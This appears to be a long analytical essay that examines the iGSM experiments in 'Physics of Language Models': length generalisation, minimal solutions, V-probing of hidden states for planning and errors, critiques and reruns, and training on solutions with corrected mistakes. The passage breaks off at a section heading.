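At 10 operations, well inside the training range, the model answered all of the widened problems correctly, even though a typical one has 11 irrelevant sentences instead of 3. At 20 operations, where a typical widened problem has 6 irrelevant sentences instead of 1, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 84.5% of standard problems. The extra sentences may not be the whole cause of this drop, because the widened hierarchy also differs in shape from the training data. Still, this is good evidence that the model would do worse on long problems with a realistic amount of irrelevant information than it did on the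 standard test.

Training on solutions that contain mistakes followed immediately by corrections can help models solve longer problems. In 2024 experiments, models trained this way reached about 94% accuracy on problems with 23 operations, without using more training tokens. A model's ability to solve longer problems therefore depends on the content of the worked solutions it sees as well as their length.

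### Does the longer test show reasoning?

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model can "truly learn some reasoning skill" instead of memorising solution templates. Davis is not impressed by the accuracy or the conclusion. He says there are so few possible calculations and sentence forms that one would expect a transformer to reach 99% accuracy on problems like the training problems. He accepts that the longer problems are technically out of distribution, but argues that they differ from the training problems only in the number of sentences, not in the type of sentence.

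He compares this to an image classifier that learns to tell cats from toasters and can then tell dogs from blenders. The new images are also out of distribution, but the classifier can still sort them by distinguishing animals from appliances, so its success is little evidence of an ability to generalise.

His description of the test is slightly off, because the cap of 20 stated quantities means that no test problem has more sentences than a training problem could have. The written solutions are longer. He is right that these problems need more steps of the same kinds. The test requires no new kind of sentence, operation or way of relating quantities.

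The analogy fits less well. Telling a dog from a blender is no harder than telling a cat from a toaster, and the classifier can do it in a single judgement. A 23-operation problem requires a longer sequence of decisions than any training problem, and each decision depends on earlier ones. The error rates above show that these decisions get much harder.

A comparison with mazes also suggests that added length is a hard kind of change for models to handle. Puduppully and colleagues discuss a 2026 study by Valmeekam and colleagues, which found that models trained on the written solutions of unrelated mazes still did well on unfamiliar types of maze. But at 20 operations, iGSM models trained on the solutions of unrelated problems were right only about as often as a program that always answers 0. One explanation Puduppully and colleagues offer is that the new mazes changed the layout within a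 grid of fixed size, while longer iGSM problems need more steps in sequence. The evidence is indirect, since these iGSM models had already fallen to 20% accuracy at 15 operations, within the training range.

Davis also disagrees with Ye and colleagues less than it seems. If a model can apply the same few kinds of step to a problem of any length, it has learned a procedure, which is what Ye and colleagues mean by reasoning as opposed to memorised templates. Davis denies that we can learn much about mathematical word problems from a model extending a narrow procedure to longer inputs. That is a separate question from whether the model looks up stored solutions, and he doesn't claim that it does.

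The decline in accuracy counts against the stronger reading of the 2024 claim. Someone who had fully mastered the procedure might make more errors per step in a long solution, but not 18 times as many. The model seems to have learned something that works almost perfectly up to the length of its training problems and then fails increasingly often over the next eight operations. Accuracy fell faster in the rerun than in the original.

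Ye and colleagues also ran a test that changes more than the problems' length. In a re-asked problem, the text stays the same, but the question is about a randomly chosen quantity instead of the last one in the chain. The 2024 models solve between 89% and 92% of these problems, depending on the setting and format. Davis doesn't discuss this result.

This is a good score on a kind of question that training never included, and it answers part of his objection. It is less good than it looks because a re-asked question usually needs fewer operations than the original. In the rerun, run A answered 98.8% of the original 15-operation questions correctly and 89.6% of the re-asked ones. Accuracy fell nine points even though the re-asked problems were usually shorter, so at least part of what the model learned depends on which quantities the training questions ask about.

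## Whether the models compute only what the question needs

The argument that these models plan rests on their solutions leaving out quantities the question doesn't need. *Physics of Language Models* calls computing everything a "level-0" skill and computing only the necessary quantities a "level-1" skill. Suppose X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the question is about Y. A level-0 solution may include E, while a level-1 solution computes only X and then Y.

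Ye and colleagues gave their models 4,096 test problems of each type, kept the fully correct solutions and counted the operations that the question didn't need. The average was 0.00 per solution, even on problems longer than any in training. They conclude that the model plans before it starts to write, since even the first line has to define something the question depends on, possibly through a dozen other quantities. People usually work this out on paper, going backwards from the question, but the model writes down none of these steps.

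Davis rejects nearly everything else in the paper, but he has no criticism of this result and finds it rather interesting. He also draws from it the stronger conclusion that the model couldn't reliably produce the shortest solution without first computing the entire solution.

A model can write a minimal solution without planning all of it in advance. At each line, it only has to find one quantity that is ready to compute and that the question depends on. Before the first line, it has to trace some path from the question back to a constant, but it doesn't need any values yet. It can repeat the search at every later line, and the text would be the same as if it had fixed the whole list of quantities at the start. Minimal solutions are therefore evidence that a model looks ahead, but only its hidden states could show whether it has a complete plan.

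### How much there was to leave out

A score of 0.00 is impressive only if the problems contain information the answer doesn't need, and most of the longest medium problems, as already noted, contain none. Puduppully and colleagues found none in 37.8% of medium problems with 15 operations and 49.9% of those with 20. For these problems, every valid solution that stays within the text is minimal.

This weakens the result but does not make it meaningless. The other 62% of the 15-operation problems have about four unneeded quantities each. The normally trained model in the rerun wrote minimal solutions to 99.9% of all problems of that length, so it must have left out nearly all of those quantities.

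### Training on solutions that compute everything

The models could also be skipping unneeded quantities because every solution they trained on was minimal. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by changing the training solutions. They trained one model only on solutions that computed every quantity in the problem, in a random valid order. They trained another on a mix of 90% such solutions and 10% minimal ones. The table gives the percentage of each model's own solutions that were minimal.

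| Operations | Problems with nothing to leave out | Normal training | 90% compute everything | 100% compute everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 37.8 | 99.9 | 73.9 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 49.9 | 98.7 | 75.2 | 50.8 |
| 23 | 60.0 | 93.8 | 77.7 | 60.9 |

The model trained only on full solutions writes minimal solutions more often as problems get longer, mainly because more of the longer problems have nothing to leave out. Its percentages are almost the same as those in the second column, so nearly all of its minimal solutions are to such problems. At 15 operations, it wrote a minimal solution to only about 4% of the problems that had something to leave out. It included 2.45 of the 2.66 unneeded quantities available in an average problem.

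A model trained on padded solutions writes padded solutions, as expected, since training rewards it for predicting the next token of such text. The experiment rules out the idea that the task itself pushes a transformer towards short solutions. But Ye and colleagues state that their training data contains only necessary steps, to imitate textbook solutions. They argue that a model can't imitate minimal solutions on new problems unless it works out which quantities are necessary, and training on padded solutions doesn't test that claim.

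The mixed model's results arguably support them. Although 90% of its training solutions computed every quantity, it wrote minimal solutions to about 58% of the 15-operation problems that had unneeded quantities. Greedy decoding probably explains the size of this effect. The full solutions spread probability over every quantity that can be computed next, while the minimal ones put it only on necessary quantities, so the most probable next quantity will usually be a necessary one. But this works only if the model can tell necessary quantities from unneeded ones.

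The models trained only on full solutions, which compute every quantity, did worse than normally trained models at 15 operations but better at 23. At 15 operations, the two models (trained with different random seeds) solved 86.5% and 90.1% of problems, compared with 98.8% for the normal model. At 23 operations they solved 68.7% and 67.0%, while the three normally trained models solved between 47.3% and 58.5%. They may have done better on the longer problems because a model that computes everything never has to decide what to skip, which would fit the idea that models fail on long problems by choosing the wrong next quantity. Another possible reason is that their training solutions were longer, because they included the unneeded steps. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

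### The question always comes at the end of the chain

The more serious objection is that training questions always ask about the last quantity in the necessary chain. Puduppully and colleagues argue that the quantities the question needs are therefore the same as those that lead to the end of the chain. A model could learn to compute towards the end while paying little attention to the question, and its solutions would look exactly like those of a model that selects what the question needs.

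They overstate this when they say the question is always about a quantity on which nothing else depends. In the original algorithm, unneeded quantities may depend on the necessary ones, including the quantity in the question. Ye and colleagues' easy example is such a case. It asks how many backpacks Central High has, and one sentence defines the number of dance studios at Riverview High as a sum that includes Central High's backpacks. A model that kept computing until it reached a quantity with no dependents would continue past the answer.

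A rule of that kind would have made the model less accurate in training, but a weaker shortcut is still possible. In most training problems, much of the text forms a chain leading to one quantity, and the question is about that quantity. A few unneeded quantities may branch off the chain, but the question is never about a quantity in the middle of it. A model could use this regularity, along with the question itself, as a strong hint about which quantities are necessary.

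### Adding sentences and moving the question

Puduppully and colleagues ran two tests on their normal model. The first uses the widened problems on which accuracy fell at 20 operations, which add unneeded sentences but leave the question at the end of the chain. The second uses re-asked problems like those of Ye and colleagues, which move the question. Each row of the table covers 1,024 problems, and the last two columns count only those the model answered correctly. The number of operations is counted before re-asking.

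| Problems | Question | Unneeded sentences | Solutions with extra steps | Extra quantities per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 20 operations | original | 1 | 0.4% | 0.00 |
| Standard, 20 operations | re-asked | 2–9 | 3.7% | 0.18 |
| Widened, 10 operations | original | 11 | 0.4% | 0.01 |
| Widened, 20 operations | original | 6 | 1.3% | 0.01 |
| Widened, 20 operations | re-asked | 6–15 | 9.6% | 0.77 |

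Adding unneeded sentences made almost no difference. With 11 of them in a typical problem, more than 99% of correct solutions contained no extra step. The 1.3% at 20 operations is about nine solutions, too few to distinguish confidently from the 0.4%. These results are good evidence for the original claim, because about a third of the unneeded quantities in these problems depend on the chain, so the model couldn't avoid extra steps just by skipping quantities disconnected from it.

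The position of the question affects padding in its own right. Part of the rise in padding could come from re-asked problems having more to leave out than the originals. But the widened problems with 10 operations offer at least as many unneeded sentences as most of the standard re-asked ones, and the model padded only 0.4% of its solutions to them.

Between 89% and 97% of the extra quantities belong to the chain that led to the original question, although such quantities make up only 18% to 28% of those the model could have added. Dividing the last column of the table by the one before it gives about five extra quantities per padded solution in the standard setting and eight in the widened one. The model rarely pads its solutions, but when it does, it seems to follow the old chain for a long stretch.

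In the manatee problem, the original question is how many organs a salt marsh has. Suppose the new question is how many salivary glands each manatee has. The solution then needs three lines: 18 ilea per manatee, 21 manatees per marsh, and 21 glands per manatee. It no longer needs the organs per manatee (16) or the organs per marsh (14), and it still doesn't need the walruses. A model that computed everything would include all three unneeded quantities, while a model still solving the old question would include the two organ totals but not the walruses.

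Puduppully and colleagues write that in this example the model "tends to compute them anyway", meaning the totals, while almost never computing the walruses. Their figures support the contrast but not "tends to", because fewer than one in ten correct solutions has any extra steps. The example is also awkward because both totals depend on the glands, so the model could write them only after it had the answer. Such a solution would fail the checker because it ends on the wrong quantity, and it would count as correctly answered only if the model went back and gave 21.

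The paper prints in full one solution that contains unnecessary steps. The original question was about the bones of a mahi mahi, and the new one is how many animals Niagara Falls Aviary has. The model begins with three lines that both questions need, then writes four that only the original question needs, the last of them about a bone in a salmon. It then abandons those steps and correctly finds the number of animals. The solution is valid, but four of its 15 lines are unnecessary.

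### What the extra steps say about planning

About 96% of correct solutions to re-asked problems are minimal in the standard setting, and 90% in the widened one. This is the main evidence for Ye and colleagues' view, and it counts against the idea that the model simply computes towards the usual end of the chain. Such a model would compute towards the old answer in most re-asked problems, and would usually take extra steps wherever the old chain branches off before the new answer. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that minimality in iGSM is a property of how the questions are posed, but their own numbers don't support this. Their claim that the standard test can't distinguish a shortcut from planning is better supported.

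The counts may understate the problem, though, because they leave out wrong answers, which make up 13% of the re-asked problems in the standard setting at 20 operations and 24% in the widened one. Following the old chain plausibly causes some of these wrong answers, and if it does, the model follows that chain more often than the table suggests.

Ye and colleagues had already reported these extra steps in 2024. Their models computed an average of 0.00 unneeded quantities per correct solution on ordinary problems, but more on re-asked ones. On re-asked problems with 20 operations, the medium question-last model averaged 0.12, compared with 0.18 in the rerun. The hard models did worse, averaging up to 0.44. In the text, Ye and colleagues round this to about half a quantity per solution on the longest problems, and they call the medium and hard models level-1 reasoners based on the ordinary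 tests.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to interpret the extra steps. Ye and colleagues treat them as planning errors, because the hidden states often already represent the extra quantities as necessary before the model writes anything. Puduppully and colleagues attribute them to training on questions that always asked about the same position in the problem. Both can be right, because a model could plan its steps but judge what is necessary partly by which position questions usually ask about. Its hidden states would then represent the steps for the usual question as necessary, and the model would write them down.

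## Reading hidden states for plans and coming errors

Minimal solutions alone can't show how much a model has worked out before it writes its first line, so Ye and colleagues examined its hidden states with a probe they designed for iGSM.

### A probe that takes a name as input

To build an ordinary linear probe, researchers freeze a trained model, run it on many texts and record the hidden state at a chosen token, usually from the last layer. They train a linear classifier to predict some property of the text from these hidden states. A linear classifier only multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, so it can't do much reasoning. If it predicts the property well on new texts, the hidden state probably encodes that property in a simple form.

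In iGSM, the interesting properties belong to particular quantities. In the manatee problem, for example, the number of salivary glands is necessary but the number of walruses isn't. The generator can produce roughly 100,000 different quantity names, so a separate classifier for each would be impractical, and the probe has to take the name as an input.

Ye and colleagues do this by adding the quantity's name to the text. To test whether the glands are necessary, they would cut off the manatee problem right after the question and append a start marker, the words "Manatee's Salivary Glands" and an end marker. They run the frozen model on this text and train a linear classifier to predict yes or no from the last layer's hidden state at the end marker. If a property involves two quantities, both names go between the markers. They call the method V-probing, where V stands for variable.

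The frozen model's training data did not include these markers, or a bare name in that position. The researchers therefore also train a small change to the input embedding, the table that gives each token its vector before the first layer. The change has rank 8, so it can shift these vectors only along eight directions in a 768-dimensional space. All the model's other layers keep their original weights.

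If the embedding change covers GPT-2's full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the probe has only about 400,000 trainable parameters, or 0.3% of the model's total. But it trains for 100,000 steps, as many as the medium model itself, with 256 examples per step in the medium setting and 128 in the hard one. With this much training, the probe might learn to do part of the task by itself, and its score would then be weaker evidence about the model.

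As a control, Ye and colleagues trained the same probes on a transformer with random weights. It has learned nothing, so whatever the probes achieve there comes from their own training. They report that all six probes did much better on the trained model than on the random one, and much better than guessing, except on the hardest of the longer problems. They also trained the probes on one set of solution templates and tested them on the held-out set.

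### Six properties of the manatee problem

The six probes test whether a quantity A is necessary for the answer, whether A depends on another quantity B (directly or through others), whether the solution already includes A's value, what that value is, whether the model could compute A in the next line, and whether A is both necessary and computable in the next line. After the model has written the first two lines of the manatee solution, which give 18 ilea per manatee and 21 manatees per marsh, the correct labels are as follows.

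| Quantity | Necessary | Depends on ilea | Known | Value | Can come next | Necessary and next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | yes | – | yes | 18 | – | – |
| Manatees per marsh | yes | yes | yes | 21 | – | – |
| Glands per manatee | yes | yes | no | none | yes | yes |
| Organs per manatee | yes | yes | no | none | no | no |
| Organs per marsh | yes | yes | no | none | no | no |
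| Walruses per estuary | no | no | no | none | yes | no |

The solution could compute the number of walruses next because the problem gives it, but a minimal solution leaves it out. The solution can't compute the number of organs per manatee until it has the number of glands.

The necessity probe runs at the end of the question, and the dependence probe runs at the end of the problem text. The dependence probe therefore runs before the model has read the question in the question-last format, but after it in the question-first format. Probes for the other four properties run at a randomly chosen point between two lines of the solution, or just before the first line.

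The "known" and "value" probe results are the least surprising because the answers appear in the text. By this point the solution already includes the number of manatees per marsh, 21, and a model that finds the right line can copy it. To work out the other four properties, the model must combine several sentences of the problem, since the text doesn't state them directly.

### What the accuracies mean

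In slides that accompany *Physics of Language Models*, the probes for necessity, dependence and "can come next" are about 99% accurate. Some probes could score high by always answering no. This would be right 83% of the time for dependence, because most pairs of quantities are unrelated, and 92% of the time for "necessary and next". Ye and colleagues therefore also report accuracy separately for cases where the true answer is yes and where it is no. The table gives the percentages for the medium model in the question-last format.

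| Probe | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on, true answer yes | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Depends on, true answer no | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Necessary and next, true answer yes | 99.3 | 96.5 | 93.4 |
| Necessary and next, true answer no | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Necessary, original question | 99.8 | 98.7 | 94.7 |
| Necessary, re-asked problem | 93.4 | 94.9 | 95.9 |

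The probe for dependence remains almost perfectly accurate on problems longer than any in training. The probe for the right next step does worse. At 23 operations, it misses about one in 15 of the quantities the model should compute next, and about one in eight in the question-first format. An overall accuracy of 99% would not reveal these misses, because few quantities are the right next step at any moment.

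The baseline for necessity is also high, at least in long problems. Puduppully and colleagues found that the longest medium problems contain hardly any unneeded quantities, so a probe that always answered "necessary" would do well on them. Combining their counts with a guess of 13 necessary quantities in a 15-operation problem and 20 in a 23-operation one gives baselines of roughly 83% and 93%. The probe's 99.8% at 15 operations is far above the baseline, but its 94.7% at 23 operations is barely above it. In the question-first format, the probe still reaches 99.2% at 23 operations.

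### Is the plan there before the first line?

Ye and colleagues conclude from these results that the model has worked out the full list of necessary quantities before it writes anything. Davis thinks this adds nothing to the finding about short solutions, but a model could also write short solutions by finding one suitable quantity at a time.

The necessity probe's results suggest that such a step-by-step search is not the full explanation. The probe correctly labels nearly every quantity in a 15-operation problem, including those the solution won't reach for another ten lines.

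The probe result doesn't fully establish the conclusion because of how V-probing works. The researchers append a quantity's name, and the frozen model processes it through all 12 layers while attending to the entire problem. The model could be working out whether the glands are necessary only after it receives the name. The random-weight control doesn't exclude this, since a trained transformer can trace dependencies and a random one can't. Training could have tuned the embedding change to trigger that ability. The embedding change can also slightly alter the vectors of the problem's own words, so the model's input isn't quite the same as in normal use.

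So the probe supports the claim that the trained model, given a quantity's name, can determine in a single pass, without writing anything down, whether the question depends on that quantity. This is still a substantial ability, because the connection can run through many other quantities. The probe's accuracy also builds up from layer to layer, as one would expect of a search that takes several steps. But this claim is somewhat weaker than saying that the model has a finished list before it writes the first line, because when it starts to write, it has to come up with a name itself. It might take that name from a list, or it might search back from the question until it reaches something it can compute.

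A researcher could come closer to supporting the stronger claim by reading the hidden states without adding a name. For example, in the question-first format, an ordinary linear probe could predict from the last token of each problem sentence whether the quantity that sentence defines is necessary. By then the model will have read the question, but not always the other sentences that determine whether the quantity is necessary.

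### Re-asked problems

The hidden states could also reflect a shortcut in which the model treats whatever leads to the end of the chain as necessary. Asking a different question about the same problem can test for this.

On the re-asked problems, the necessity probe for question-last models is 89.6% to 95.9% accurate. At 15 operations in the medium setting, accuracy falls from 99.8% on the original problems to 93.4%, and at 21 operations in the hard setting, it falls from 99.6% to 89.6%. The drop shrinks as problems get longer. At 23 operations, the probe does slightly better on the re-asked problems than on the originals, probably because a re-asked question usually needs fewer steps.

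These lower scores are in one way better evidence of planning than the 99.8%. Re-asked problems contain more unneeded quantities, so always answering "necessary" would score much worse. A probe whose labels still matched the old question would mislabel every quantity that only the old question needs, often several per problem. The error rate in the medium setting is about 5%, or roughly one wrong label per problem. So most of the time, the hidden states must reflect the question the model has actually read.

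The remaining errors could come from the model or from the probe. Ye and colleagues trained the probes on the same kind of data as the model, so the probes' training data also included only questions about the end of the chain. The model's hidden state might contain the right information in a form that the probe wasn't trained to detect. Training a new probe on re-asked problems would help settle this. If it reached 99%, the errors would be mostly the original probe's fault.

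Probe accuracy here is much higher for question-first models, at 98.1% to 98.5% in the medium setting and 96.1% to 97.2% in the hard one. A likely reason is that a question-first model can use the question while it reads each sentence, whereas a question-last model has only the question's few tokens in which to combine everything. Yet question-first models don't write shorter solutions. On re-asked medium problems with 20 operations, their correct solutions contain an average of 0.15 unneeded quantities, compared with 0.12 for question-last models. If the probes read the plan that the model follows, models with higher probe accuracy should take fewer unneeded steps, but in this comparison they don't.

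### Dependence between every pair of quantities

In the question-last format, the dependence probe is about 99% accurate before the model has read any question, and it is just as accurate when the question doesn't need A. A person would normally start from the question and ignore the quantities it doesn't need. The training solutions contain only necessary steps, so Ye and colleagues argue that nothing in the data teaches the model to relate every quantity to every other. They call this a "level-2" skill and describe it as the first evidence that a language model can learn useful skills beyond those it needs to fit its training data. They also suggest that it may be an early sign of where general intelligence in AI could come from.

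Davis replies that this misunderstands the training objective. The model is trained to predict the next token, he argues, and knowing which quantities depend on which would help with that. He compares the result to the long-known fact that transformers learn associations between words, and calls it neither surprising nor new.

He doesn't explain how dependence would help, but the generator's design suggests at least two ways. The model's training text includes the problems as well as the solutions, and the dependency graph has no cycles. Suppose a problem says that the number of glands equals the number of manatees per marsh, which is 3 more than the number of ilea. If the sentence defining the ilea comes later, it can't mention the glands, the manatees per marsh or anything else that depends on the ilea. A model that tracks dependence will assign these names a lower probability and so predict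 the sentence better.

Knowing the dependencies early helps more with predicting the question, which the model also has to do when the question comes last. The question always asks about the end of the necessary chain, so a model that knows the dependencies by the end of the problem text can narrow down which quantity that is. In the manatee problem, it could guess that the question will be about the organs in a salt marsh, because all the other sentences except the one about walruses lead there.

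Davis's reply therefore seems to answer the claim that the skill goes beyond fitting the data. Ye and colleagues are right that writing the solutions requires only the necessary quantities, but the model learns to predict the rest of the text too. Working out all the dependencies early is also practical when the question comes last, because the text before it doesn't fully determine which quantities will matter. The model therefore treats the quantities that turn out to be unnecessary the same way as the others.

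His reply doesn't refute the finding itself, and his comparison with word associations understates it. A model can store an association between "manatee" and "ileum" in its weights because it is the same in every text, but the glands depend on the ilea only in this problem, so the model has to work out that dependency from shuffled sentences.

Davis has a harder time explaining the results of the "can come next" probe. Halfway through a solution, the model has already read the question, and the rest of the text will never mention the number of walruses. Predicting the next token therefore gives the model no reason to track whether it could compute that number now. Yet for unneeded quantities like this one, the probe is right at least 98.2% of the time in the medium question-last setting, whether the true answer is yes or no. Perhaps the model works out which of all the quantities it can compute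 next and then picks out the necessary ones, so it tracks the walruses only as a by-product. The concern about V-probing applies here too, because the model may work out the answer only when the probe supplies the quantity's name.

### Errors that show up in advance

The probes' predictions can also be compared with the models' mistakes, and unneeded steps are the simpler case. Ye and colleagues collected the unneeded quantities that the models wrote in correct solutions to re-asked problems, and checked whether the necessity probe had marked them as necessary before the first line. For the medium question-last model with greedy decoding, the probe had wrongly marked 51% to 68% of them as necessary, depending on problem length. For the hard question-last model, it had wrongly marked 76% to 83%. The probe's error rate over all quantities in these problems is only 4% to 10%.

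They conclude that unneeded steps come from errors in the model's planning, and a model that used a step's position to help determine whether it was needed would make such errors. But the same pattern could arise without any plan, because the model and the probe were both trained on questions about the end of the chain and each could have learned the same bias separately.

The other kind of mistake makes the solution wrong. The researchers looked at the first incorrect quantity in each failed solution, where the model began to define something whose inputs it hadn't yet computed. The correct label for such a quantity is "no" on both "can come next" and "necessary and next". The table shows the percentage of cases in which the probes gave that label just before the error, compared with their accuracy over all quantities, for question-last models with greedy decoding.

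| Probe | Medium, 20 operations | Medium, 23 operations | Hard, 28 operations | Hard, 32 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can come next, all quantities | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Can come next, first wrong quantity | 75.8 | 70.9 | 57.1 | 62.5 |
| Necessary and next, all quantities | 99.2 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Necessary and next, first wrong quantity | 52.2 | 42.5 | 42.9 | 47.2 |

Across all lengths, formats and decoding methods, the "can come next" probe is right about the first wrong quantity between 57% and 77% of the time. This is a large drop from 99%, and it shows that many errors are visible in the hidden states before the model writes them. But in most cases the probe correctly indicated that the quantity wasn't ready, and the model defined it anyway. The "necessary and next" probe explains more of the errors, since it was wrong about roughly half of these quantities. Ye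 and colleagues overstate this result when they write that the errors "mainly stem from" wrong internal predictions of this kind.

At 23 operations, the medium model's greedy accuracy was 76.8%, which means about 950 failures in 4,096 problems. The comparison covers 669 first wrong quantities. If both figures come from the same test, about 30% of the failures began with some other kind of mistake, and the 385 cases where the "necessary and next" probe was wrong make up about 40% of all failures.

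The researchers also conclude that many mistakes are systematic and don't come merely from randomness in generating the text. Under greedy decoding this is true of every mistake, because the method involves no randomness. The errors that the probes miss must therefore also come from the model's computation, perhaps from a step after it has begun to write a name. For example, the names of two quantities can start with the same few words, and a model might go wrong only where the names differ.

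Another possible explanation of the match is that some quantities are hard to judge. For example, organs per manatee is nearly ready to compute when the solution has computed the ilea but not the glands, so both the model and a probe might wrongly treat it as ready. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare each wrong quantity with others that were nearly ready at the same point but that the model didn't choose. The figures for all quantities are a weak comparison because they include many easy cases.

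### How far a probe can predict an error

The slides for *Physics of Language Models* claim more than these figures support. They state that if the model wrongly computes a quantity as necessary, it will likely write that quantity in its solution. The experiments measured the reverse, how often the probe had mislabelled a quantity as necessary when the model did write it. The two rates can differ greatly, just as a smoke alarm can sound at every fire even though most of its alarms come from someone making toast.

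A rough calculation suggests that the model does not write most of the unneeded quantities that the necessity probe marks as necessary. The printed example from the hard setting has 21 operations and 33 quantities, 18 of them necessary and 15 unneeded. On re-asked problems of that length, the probe mislabels about one quantity in ten, or a little over three per problem. The model writes only 0.34 unneeded quantities per correct solution. Even if only half of the wrong labels are unneeded quantities marked as necessary, the model writes at most about one in five of them.

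This weakens the idea that the probe reads a plan that the model then carries out. It also matters for using a probe's warnings to trigger retries, because most warnings would be false alarms.

Davis objects that none of this explains why mistakes happen. In his view, one of the two conclusions vaguely describes the kinds of errors, and the other gives a little information about when they arise. He is partly right, because a wrong label in the hidden states itself needs an explanation, and the probes don't provide one. But about half of the wrong steps go with a misjudgement of readiness, and researchers can use that finding to decide which skill to improve.

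Ye and colleagues also looked at failed solutions by GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which they had given five worked examples and simpler arithmetic. These models made the same two kinds of mistake, computing unneeded quantities and starting on quantities before computing the values they depended on. The researchers couldn't probe the models because OpenAI doesn't release their weights, so the similarity is known only from the written text.

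### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Even a perfect probe shows only that the hidden states contain information, which the model may not use when it writes. Ye and colleagues' strongest evidence that the model uses it is that the probe's errors correlate with the model's own, but that correlation has several possible causes.

Researchers usually settle such questions by intervening, which means changing the hidden states while the model runs and checking whether its output changes as predicted. Several studies from 2026 do this for other tasks. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) first shows that small transformers encode a belief about a hidden cause, and treats this only as a prerequisite for saying that the models reason in a Bayesian way (that is, by updating probabilities on evidence). The study then shifts the hidden states along the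 direction that encodes the belief. The models' predictions about several unobserved variables move together, as Bayes's rule requires.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) is closer to iGSM, because it concerns graphs that a model has to infer from its input. It uses pairs of inputs generated from different graphs, and copies the hidden state at the final position of one run into the other. In the later layers, this shifts the model's predictions towards the neighbours in the graph the hidden state came from. The effect extends to connections that never appeared in the receiving input, so the model isn't just repeating what it has read. In a related test, adding the average difference in hidden states between the two kinds of graph recovers about 45% of the full effect, while random vectors of the same size do almost nothing.

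*H-Probes* (2026) falls between work on invented tasks and work on ordinary math problems. It probes language models for position in a hierarchy and tests the probes by ablation, comparing the effect of removing the probes' directions with the effect of removing control directions. It also applies the probes to GSM8K solutions, where another language model has to judge which step depends on which, so any error in that judgement also affects the probes' labels. iGSM avoids this problem because its generator supplies the exact graph.

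As of October 2026, no published study seems to have made such an intervention on a model trained on iGSM, or to have repeated the probing. The ICLR proceedings version of *Physics of Language Models* omits the technical details of the probes and refers readers to the full paper. Puduppully and colleagues did no probing in their rerun, though they argue that researchers need counterfactual tests before inferring a mechanism from a model's written solutions. Their models did far worse on long problems than the 2024 models, so the probe accuracies at those lengths could well differ too.

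To test whether hidden states guide the solution to the manatee problem, a researcher could run the model on the same text with two different questions, one about the organs in a marsh and the other about the glands in a manatee. They would copy the hidden states for the whole of one question into the run with the other. If the model then solved the copied question, those states would be guiding the solution. Changing the status of a single quantity would be a more precise test. If the researcher could make the hidden states represent the walruses as necessary, and the model then wrote a line about walruses, this would be strong evidence that it follows a plan. The researcher would first have to find where the model stores this information during normal use. V-probing can't show this because it reads the hidden state only after someone has added the quantity's name.

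## Training on mistakes followed by corrections

The most common mistake of a model trained on iGSM is to start defining a quantity before computing its inputs, and the model can't delete what it has written. Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models* tests whether a model can learn to correct this mistake immediately, without a second round of prompting to check the finished solution.

### Letting a probe trigger a second attempt

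Ye and colleagues first tried to fix the mistakes without changing the model. The "can come next" probe often labels the first wrong quantity as not ready, a pattern they call regret. They argue that a model choosing a name has to compare all the candidates at once and may pick one that isn't ready. Once it has written the name, attention can focus on that one quantity, and a missing input is easier to detect. This fits how the probe works, since it also reads the hidden state only after the name.

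In the "retry upon regret" experiment, the probe checks each sentence of the solution. If it indicates that the quantity wasn't ready to be computed, the program deletes the sentence and the model writes another, using random sampling so that the new attempt can differ from the first. The program allows at most ten retries per solution.

Ye and colleagues tried two trained detectors, both about 99% accurate. One was the original probe, which needs half as many training tokens as the medium model. The other changed a few more weights and needed only 0.25% as many, so a model that has seen only correct solutions can learn to detect errors with little extra training. Both detectors improved problem-solving accuracy only slightly, though more than beam search did. Accuracy rose from 78% to about 80% on medium question-last problems with 23 operations, and by about two points on hard problems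 with 32 operations.

A perfect detector, which gets the right answer from the dependency graph, did much better, so the last 1% of detection accuracy matters a great deal. The probe is also much less accurate than its average on the quantities that the model wrongly chooses, as the previous section showed. Even so, at 23 operations it flagged enough of them that correct rewrites could have rescued up to about 12% of all problems. The actual gain was about a sixth of that.

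The procedure itself probably loses some of the rest. Rewriting until the probe detects no error favors the mistakes that the probe misses. False alarms also do harm. With an error rate of 1% and about 20 sentences, nearly one solution in five would have at least one. If several quantities are ready to compute, the model can pick another. But where only one correct step is possible, as at every line of the manatee solution, the probe may reject that step repeatedly until the model writes something wrong or runs out of retries.

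### Putting the mistakes into the training text

The alternative is to train a new model on solutions that already contain mistakes and corrections, which Ye and colleagues call retry data. Before each line of a correct solution, the generator inserts a wrong start with probability p. It picks a random quantity that can't be computed yet, writes "Define [name] as", and adds a special back marker to show that the solution abandons this start. It then inserts another wrong start with the same probability, so a line has at least two before it with probability p². At p = 0.2 this gives about one wrong start for every four correct lines, and at p = 0.5 about one for every line.

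For the manatee problem, these are the possible wrong starts among the six quantities discussed earlier.

| Next correct line | Wrong starts that could come before it |
|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee = 18 | manatees per marsh, glands per manatee, organs per manatee, organs per marsh |
| Manatees per marsh = 21 | glands per manatee, organs per manatee, organs per marsh |
| Glands per manatee = 21 | organs per manatee, organs per marsh |
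| Organs per manatee = 16 | organs per marsh |
| Organs per marsh = 14 | none |

A training solution might begin to define the organs per marsh, give the back marker, and then compute the ilea. It might next begin to define the glands, give the marker again, and compute the manatees per marsh. The walruses never appear as a wrong start, because the solution could compute their number at any time. The mistakes in retry data are therefore steps that come too early. An unnecessary quantity counts as a mistake only if the solution can't compute it yet.

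The wrong starts contain no arithmetic. Each one breaks off before it is given a letter or a value, so no false number enters the calculation.

There were good reasons to expect training on mistakes followed by corrections to fail. A model learns to predict the next token, so text full of mistakes might teach it to make them. And if the aim is a solution without mistakes, it isn't obvious why training on "A, no, B" should work better than training on "B" alone.

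### More mistakes, higher accuracy

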